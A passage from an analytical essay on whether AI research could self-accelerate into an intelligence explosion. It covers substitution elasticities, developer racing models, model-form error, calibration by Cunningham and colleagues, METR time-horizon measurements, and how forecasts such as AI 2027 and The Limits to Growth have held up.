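They say their other checks give qualitatively similar results, with substitutes in one form and complements in the other. One check doesn't fit that description. It calculates the price of computing power differently, which lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. This is on the complements side of the boundary of 1, although with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could easily be 1. So even within the form that favours an explosion, a choice about how to prepare the data can change the answer.

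Researchers disagree about this bottleneck. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI argued that complements are common in the rest of the economy and that this should count as evidence about AI, though it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that fixed computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but finds plausible ways around both.

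The elasticity σ may also change as AI research grows, as Whitfill agreed in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. If it started above 1 and later fell below it, progress could explode for a while and then slow down. A sweep over constant values of σ would include explosions and slowdowns, but no run in which one turns into the other.

### Races between developers

The same problem appears in models of strategy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous in this model.

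A case with two teams shows why. Suppose their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and each team thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both do best with a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead. The average lead is 1/6, so the average risk is 83%. When the teams are equally capable, each keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other until none is left.

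With two teams, the result of this comparison depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, which means a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. The result looks structural because it stays the same however widely capabilities are spread and however hostile the teams are.

Suppose luck also matters, so that a team's chance of winning is 50% when the scores are level and rises steadily to 100% at a lead of 0.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, both now choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If they know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses 0.5 + Δ/3 and the other team chooses 0.5 − Δ/3. The leader is also more likely to win, so the expected safety of the winner is:

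(0.5 + Δ/3)² + (0.5 − Δ/3)² = 0.5 + 2Δ²/9

Information now lowers the risk whenever the teams are unequal. The average reduction is small, from 50% to about 49%, but with the largest possible lead the risk falls to 44%. The two versions imply opposite answers to whether AI companies should publish their capabilities. Choosing between them requires knowing how much luck affects who wins, and the original model has no parameter for that.

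Li and colleagues give another example, in which developers move AI researchers from improving capabilities to work such as safety. If the share moved is fixed, the singularity comes later but still comes. With λ at 1, moving 99% of researchers would make the wait a hundred times as long. A share that rises with capability can remove the singularity altogether, but an analyst who swept only fixed shares, from 0% to 99%, could conclude that moving researchers never prevents an explosion. With r at 1.386, growth slows to exponential if the share reaches 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Removing the singularity doesn't guarantee safety, because whether oversight keeps up with AI depends on a separate equation.

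### When the equation is only slightly wrong

All these examples involve large changes to the equation. Philosophers of science have also debated whether a very small error in the equation can ruin a forecast, a problem Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use a population of fish in a pond. Let x be the population as a fraction of its maximum, and let u = x(1 − x). A forecaster believes that next season's population will be 4u. After simplifying, the true rule in their example is:

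next x = 3.92u + 0.32u²

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single season. Starting both at 0.2 gives these populations:

| Season | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

By the eighth season the forecast is useless. The forecaster could run many slightly different starting populations to allow for errors in counting the fish, but every run would follow the wrong rule, so the resulting probabilities could be badly misleading even if the allowance for counting errors was correct. A sweep wouldn't help either, because replacing the 4 with another number can't produce the u² term.

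*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) replied that this can happen but that nobody has shown it to be common. It argued that the mathematical results cited by the other side don't show whether errors in a model's form usually ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does. The fish example gives this reply some support, because small errors roughly double each season on average under the forecaster's rule, so a counting error of 0.005 would also ruin the forecast within about seven or eight seasons. The important difference is that better counting reduces the counting error but not the error in the rule.

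The reply is convincing for simple growth equations. In dA/dt = f(A), the time to reach any level is the sum of dA/f(A) over the levels below it. If a rival equation's growth rate is always within 10% of the original's, each part of that sum changes by at most about 11%, and so does the total. A forecast of ten years could be wrong by at most about 13 months. Chaos can't magnify the error, because A only rises along a single path.

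This guarantee requires the two equations to stay close at every level AI passes through, including levels far beyond current data. A^1.1 and A log A are almost identical near the point where the analyst measures them, but the ratio between them grows without limit. The main danger for AI forecasts is that two equations give similar results now but diverge later, which can happen without chaos.

### Trying rival equations

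The obvious remedy is to check whether different models give the same result, as Levins did in ecology. An analyst can include Cobb-Douglas and several values of σ, replace smooth growth with rounds, or add a delay.

Upper limits are another useful addition. Ord notes that in models based on a simple power law, diminishing returns alone can never bring progress to a halt, which is a by-product of the form. Subtracting a second term changes this:

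dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

While f(A) is small compared with K, the extra term hardly changes the growth given by the original equation. As f(A) approaches K, growth slows to zero. With f(A) = A² and K = 1 million, A would level off at 1,000. But the analyst has to choose K and can't estimate it from early data, because the extra term has almost no effect at that stage.

Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover far more equations than an analyst could run. Ord's argument about rounds of fixed length applies to every finite function f. Li and colleagues prove a similarly broad result for progress that comes in separate improvements, which arrive at random times and have random sizes. For any distribution of those sizes, an explosion is certain when returns to research are above 1 and impossible otherwise. The threshold from the smooth equation therefore doesn't depend on progress being smooth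 or predictable. The proof still assumes that improvements are independent and always positive, and that returns stay constant.

An analyst can also avoid choosing a complete form for the equation by letting its elasticities change, as Cunningham and colleagues do. Adding experimental computing power, data and other possible bottlenecks does not change their condition for acceleration, but it gives reasons why the elasticities in that condition might fall. Letting elasticities change requires fewer assumptions than fixing an exponent, but gives less guidance about the future.

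None of these methods can include an influence that nobody has thought of, and the rival models may all leave out the same one. For example, many recent models use A for the efficiency of AI. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of AI labour, and that nobody has yet used them to model an explosion of intelligence itself. Even if the models agree, we can't learn from them what would happen if AI also became able to do kinds of research that no number of today's systems could do.

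*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It divides AI research into many complementary tasks and separates two effects of better technology: AI does more work per unit of computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The second effect matters because a bottleneck weakens as its share falls. In the earlier formula with σ at 0.5, cutting the weight of the fixed input from one half to one twentieth would raise the ceiling from 2 to 20. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether that requirement would prevent an explosion. An analyst could combine it with the form that Whitfill and Wu use, then add delays and a limit on capability, but would have to guess more unmeasured parameters with each addition.

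## Can the unknown parameters be measured?

If researchers can measure the parameters that decide the outcome, a sweep is a stopgap until they have the data, but if they can't, it may be the best method available.

Cunningham and colleagues are fairly optimistic and think researchers may be able to measure how strongly AI's capabilities speed up AI research without fully understanding those capabilities. They call estimating the whole feedback loop and tracking it over time "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) are more pessimistic. *Estimating Idea Production* surveys methods for estimating returns to research and concludes that the problems of choosing what to measure "appear largely intractable with current techniques".

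### How the effects in a feedback loop combine

Cunningham and colleagues break the growth exponent p down into separate elasticities. Each is the percentage change that a 1% change in one quantity causes in another, with everything else held fixed.

One way to model AI research is to draw a diagram of arrows from inputs to outputs and give each arrow an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability makes algorithms improve 0.3% faster. The rise in efficiency then speeds up improvement by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Elasticities along a loop multiply because the output of each arrow is the input to the next.

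Efficiency also affects its own improvement directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. Suppose this direct elasticity is 0.5. Both effects follow from the same 1% rise, so they add up to 1.1%. The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

direct elasticity + (efficiency to capability × capability to improvement) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the speed of improvement divided by the level already reached. If the level rises by 1% and the speed by 1.1%, the growth rate rises by about 0.1%, even with no extra researchers or computing power. If a shortage of computing power cut the 0.3 to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

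Better AI also earns money, which can be spent on more chips and data. Adding up the elasticities no longer works when several quantities accumulate at once, so Cunningham and colleagues put them in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This is the same kind of measure as the spectral radius in Burtsev's networks. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the loops to be slower.

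### The calibration

To use existing data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

returns to research × (capability to research effort) × (efficiency to capability) > 1

The first factor is the r of earlier sections. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Growth in research effort should be an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. Outsiders don't know the shares, but staff and experimental computing power have both roughly tripled each year, so the relative weights of those two hardly affect the average.

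The third factor is about 6.5. It comes from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On this estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence about the second factor, so they worked out how large it would have to be. It must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so the 4.5 points gained from one doubling must at least double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

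They then made a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Since 1.09^16 is about 4, that is 9% per point. Meeting the threshold throughout would have required a gain of 1.15^16, or about ninefold. (The 15% is rounded down. An exact conversion gives nearly 17% per point and almost twelvefold overall, which widens the gap.)

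Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The engineers estimated it themselves, and it covers only human work, while research also needs experiments. If labour and computing power had equal weight, as in the Cobb-Douglas example, making labour four times as productive would only double research effort, an increase of about 4% per point. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point over the same span.

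They also describe a way to calculate the second factor from spending, by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number for how much a more capable AI is worth compared with extra copies. Existing estimates of that number are about 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 its entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low.

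All this suggests the feedback was, on average, too weak to sustain itself over those 16 points. But the recent figure could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point. Even a twofold gain would just about meet the threshold if it came in the last five points. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

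The threshold itself depends on a disputed input. The table recalculates it for each estimate of efficiency growth that they list, keeping their other values:

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | main training stage, small models | 0.42 |
| 2.5x | main training stage, largest models | 0.18 |
| 3x | main training stage (the value they use) | 0.15 |
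| 3.5x | whole process | 0.13 |
| 10x | whole process | 0.07 |

Their rough estimate for the second factor is 0.09, so if the last row were right, AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration.

These estimates also depend on the form of the equation. Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually calculate it as the growth in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain, assuming that capability depends on A × T, where A is efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, in which capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. The two formulas give the same result as long as A is no larger than T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 under both formulas, but raising A further to 1,000 increases capability only under the first. Data from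 years when computing power was growing quickly might not distinguish the formulas, yet they have different implications for whether better algorithms could sustain progress without more hardware.

### What laboratories could disclose

AI companies could fill many of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for measurements that they could share publicly:

| Unknown | Existing evidence | What they ask for |
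|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Conflicting estimates, with little data on models since 2024 | Training compute of newer models, and efficiency gains at several scales |
| Where research money goes | Rough figures for staff and experiments, none for running AI researchers | Spending on each input over time, and staff numbers by role and seniority |
| AI's contribution to research | Self-reports and benchmarks | The share of technical advances that AI produced, and controlled trials of more capable models |
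| Whether computing power can replace staff | Inconclusive estimates | Experiments that give teams random amounts of each |

The last request would be expensive, although Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. A laboratory could reduce the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiment. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, researchers and computing power are probably complements.

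METR has run one small experiment on how AI's contribution to research grows with spending. It compared the returns to spending on AI agents and on people to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that running more AI researchers would soon stop helping. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and better AI systems might get further before levelling off.

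A disclosed figure might also go out of date quickly. Suppose training involves two processes, and AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. If both initially need the same amount, eliminating that process would only halve the total. A laboratory could measure an elasticity above 1 early in that improvement and well below 1 soon afterwards.

### Estimating returns to research

Returns to research seem easier to measure, since people have been improving software for decades. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on that record in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their basic method was to compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For algorithms in general, they used a median efficiency gain of 28% a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by about 7% a year,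 so r came out at 28/7, or 4. For particular fields, they used more careful statistical estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They considered vision the most relevant of the specific fields, but its 90% range was 0.8 to 2.4. Adjustments similar to those of Davidson and Houlden gave a best guess of about 1 to 4 for AI, or about 0.5 to 2 if computing power stops growing.

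This last range covers very different futures. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so fewer than four fit into the first year. If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into three and a half months, although physical limits would prevent this.

Some of the spread between fields is probably real, but some comes from decisions about what to count. Erdil and colleagues ask whether research on chess engines should include only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. If the first group doubles in size every nine months, r is 0.75, and if the second doubles every two years, r is 2. The same history would then support a slowdown under the first count and an explosion under the second. Counting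 people also leaves out the growing computing power used in their experiments.

Ideally, researchers would choose the measure of research effort that best explains the data, but Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This doesn't mean that research is useless, because effort and efficiency both tend to rise smoothly over time, and a short record of two rising curves contains little information about how one affects the other. A longer record would help only if effort sometimes sped up or slowed down.

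### Fitted trends also move

METR's time horizons rest on much more direct measurement, since METR runs AI systems on tasks and times people on many of the same ones. But the trend still depends on which years an analyst includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The yearly growth in the last column is arithmetic from its doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
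|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours, or about a year of human work, would take 2.1 years at the fastest of the three new rates, 3.1 at the middle one and 4.6 at the slowest. Someone who thinks progress sped up permanently in 2024 should prefer the fastest rate, but that rate is estimated from fewer models over a shorter period. Choosing a starting year therefore partly means assuming a form for the trend, and the fitting procedure can't determine that form.

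Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for old models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take people eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable ways to fit the curve would lower them by up to 35%. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally fails very short tasks. If METR counts all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate drops to nine hours. Better results shorten the time horizon here because the fitted curve no longer has to allow for failures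 on short tasks and can fall more steeply. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to about seven hours. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

The doubling times have been more stable than the individual horizons. A chart by Poleg, which uses a later version of METR's results, shows a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The January confidence interval for the trend since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, far narrower than the ranges forecasters choose for r. Measurement can therefore rule out large parts of a sweep even when it doesn't determine a single value.

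Measurement is weakest for the most capable systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could do months of research by itself still has to extrapolate well beyond that. In a separate 2026 METR post, one of the original work's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

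### Why precision matters most near a threshold

An error of the same size can be harmless or decisive, depending on how far the estimate is from the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns to research separately for AI's efficiency and for the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both must be above 1 for an explosion. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows what the same proportional uncertainty would mean around other central estimates, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

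| Central estimate | Chance that the true value is above 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% |
| 1.07 | 56% |
| 3 | 99% |

If the estimate were 3, the existing data would be enough to tell whether the true value is above 1. But the estimate is 1.07, so halving the uncertainty would raise the probability that the true value is above 1 only from 56% to 62%. Raising it to 95% would require shrinking the uncertainty to about a tenth of its present size. If errors fell with the square root of the amount of data, as they often do, this would take over 100 times as much data. Better data might also move the central estimate away from 1, which would make the question much easier to answer.

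The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. A Monte Carlo simulation that varied all the inputs produced an explosion in 49% of draws. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning everything else would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

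Cunningham and colleagues also count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns. The 49% depends on the model and the assumed distributions, but the simulation is still useful for deciding which figure to request from AI companies first.

As Ord showed, even a perfect measurement of today's returns couldn't confirm a singularity. If r is close to 1, the measurement might not change near-term plans much either. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. Software then improves about a thousandfold in just under nine months if r is 1.05, and in about twelve months if r is 0.95. If the first doubling takes six months instead, both times become six times as long. The speed of the first doubling therefore affects the time to a thousandfold gain far more than whether r is slightly above or below 1, and a laboratory could measure that speed directly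 as the doubling happened.

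## Have forecasts built on guessed parameters held up?

When nobody can measure a parameter, people can still check how earlier forecasts that relied on guessed parameters turned out. They first have to decide what counts as success, which differs between a conditional model and a dated forecast.

### Two kinds of success

A conditional model succeeds if its result follows whenever its conditions hold. Suppose a modeller claims that progress accelerates when returns to research are above 1. The claim fails if researchers measure returns above 1, find the other assumptions satisfied, and still see progress slow down. If 2030 passes without explosive progress, the claim could still be true, because returns may have been below 1.

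A forecast of when something will happen can be wrong even if its equations are right, because one wrong input can move the date. But a single outcome is a weak test of a forecast. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one, so only a long series of forecasts can show whether the stated odds are accurate.

A conditional model is easy to mistake for a forecast because it needs particular parameter values to run and produces a curve plotted against years. A detailed story can be misread in the same way. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to come true. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI and that their medians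 were later. If someone gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Several newspapers overstated the change by comparing the old mode with the new medians. Some also mistook Lifland's results, which the group's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's.

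### The Limits to Growth

The best-documented precedent is *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows, Randers and Behrens, 1972). It used World3, a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, which assumed that past policies would continue, resources ran short and industry and population collapsed during the twenty-first century. With twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, population and industry levelled off because births and investment were limited and technology improved. The book presented the runs as ways the system tends to behave, not as exact predictions, but many readers took the standard run as a forecast.

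Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex replied in *Models of Doom* (1973). They let technology add to usable resources and reduce pollution by a small percentage every year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely. A simple calculation shows why such a change matters more than a larger starting stock. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, roughly what World3 assumed, but use grows by 4% a year:

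| Change to the assumptions | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Twice as much of the resource | 76 |
| Technology cuts the amount needed per unit of output by 2% a year | 90 |
| Technology cuts it by 5% a year | never |

An analyst who varied only the size of the resource stock would find that the resource always runs out, but that result is an artefact of the model's form. The World3 team objected that assuming technology improves by a steady percentage, without costs or delays, amounts to assuming there are no limits. The objection is fair, but the remaining disagreement is about how technology behaves, which neither side could settle by running the model.

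World3's output was also sensitive to its parameter values. When Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) changed three parameters governing industrial capital by 10% each from 1975 onwards, which was less than the uncertainty in their values, the population collapse disappeared.

In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington (2021) compared later data with four scenarios from a revised version of World3. The closest fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. The worst fit was a scenario in which the world deliberately stabilises. But the scenarios stay fairly close together until about 2020, so decades of data had done little to show whether collapse or mild decline was more likely. The model described growth reasonably well, but its famous claim was about what happens afterwards.

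### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. She put probabilities on several very uncertain quantities and got a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 she moved her personal median to about 2040, partly because AI had continued to improve as models grew, and partly because she was picturing a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research. Lowering the bar should make the date earlier even without new evidence, so the ten-year revision shouldn't all be counted as error in the original forecast.

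AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a "surprisingly good track record". Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg has given even odds of it by 2028. But neither date has arrived, so the praise depends on the group's expectation that AGI is close. The clearest forecast whose date has passed is Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010, which was wrong. He later changed the date to 2040.

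Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's, originally gave 2040. The group reports that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for computing power and algorithms, both of which advanced faster than Davidson expected. Part of that shift may come from fixing the model error mentioned earlier rather than from the new data.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it made predictions for particular months. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with events and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

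| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. For time horizons, the accuracy of the forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve the group had published.

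The overall figure also depends on how the group averages. Averaging by category gives 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, and the group thinks that gives one subject too much weight. In the story, full coding automation arrives at the start of 2027. At a constant 65% of the story's pace, it would arrive in late 2027, and at 84%, around May 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the 65% date to mid-2028.

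*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favourable, finding that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres, while the speed-up of AI research, the most important part of the story, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. A reply from the *AI 2027* side pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is accelerating research. The group itself said the speed-up was behind schedule mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up.

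In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. The August range is based on a different set of predictions that omits the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counts. The group also recorded a clear miss for mid-2026, when China merges its AI projects in the story.

Even if a forecast's early predictions were all correct, that would be little evidence about its later ones. Two curves can nearly coincide for years and then separate, as the comparison of A^1.1 with A log A showed.

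### What moved the automated-coder dates

The AI Futures group has changed its dates several times since *AI 2027*, and it publishes enough detail to show why. The December 2025 model delayed the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, with Lifland's median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. AI Futures Project gives approximate contributions to the five-year delay:

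| Reason | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at 80% reliability grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | new data |
| Other revised parameters | 0.4 years | mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before full coding automation | 2 years | form, including a bug |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | projected inputs |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year | form |

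New measurements account for about an eighth of the delay, and changes to the equations for more than half. The old model was built on an unnoticed assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find, and no sweep of its parameters would have exposed it.

The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added results for newer AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They based these changes on new data, but each still had to decide how much weight to give the recent trend.

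Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This changed how he interpreted measured time horizons, not the measurements themselves. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by just over six months at four months per doubling. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the faster doubling time probably mattered more. Lifland's median moved at least as far, even though the update doesn't mention any cut in his requirement.

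In August 2026, AI Futures Project added methods that avoid guessing the required time horizon. Its favourite starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A factor of 1 means no help, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that what is left grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 and changing one value at a time gives:

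| Value changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

This method is an improvement because the guessed endpoint matters much less than today's uplift, which companies could measure with controlled trials. However, a reader objected that a large speed-up for human programmers doesn't show that AI could work without them, and the method does depend on inferring one from the other.

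A third method extrapolates revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his parameters. The group admits it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Critics of Levins raised the same problem, that models that agree may not be independent.

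The August update also changed the group's forecasts to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a late arrival no longer counts against the forecast. The group thinks this version is more informative, but it makes the dates harder to score, because somebody has to judge how fast progress would have been without the slowdown.

### The November 2026 revision

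Less than three months later, new evidence differed sharply from the model's forecasts. Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic published a report on 5 November. They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

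All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's entire research staff, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

One of their methods keeps the August model but discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs give a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a reasonable way to use new data if the model's equations are right, but a result that the model gave only a 4% chance makes those equations more doubtful, and filtering doesn't change them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

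Unlike the December 2025 revision, this one came mostly from a new measurement, which outsiders can't examine properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. The result is also a range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone sped it up by a factor of about 1.2, close to what some forecasters already expected. Zvi (called thezvi earlier) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi thought the companies' own statements should have prepared people for METR's result. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

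*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that forecasters are updating too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research, but many people with long timelines expect the delay to come after that automation, for example in collecting data from other fields. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration.

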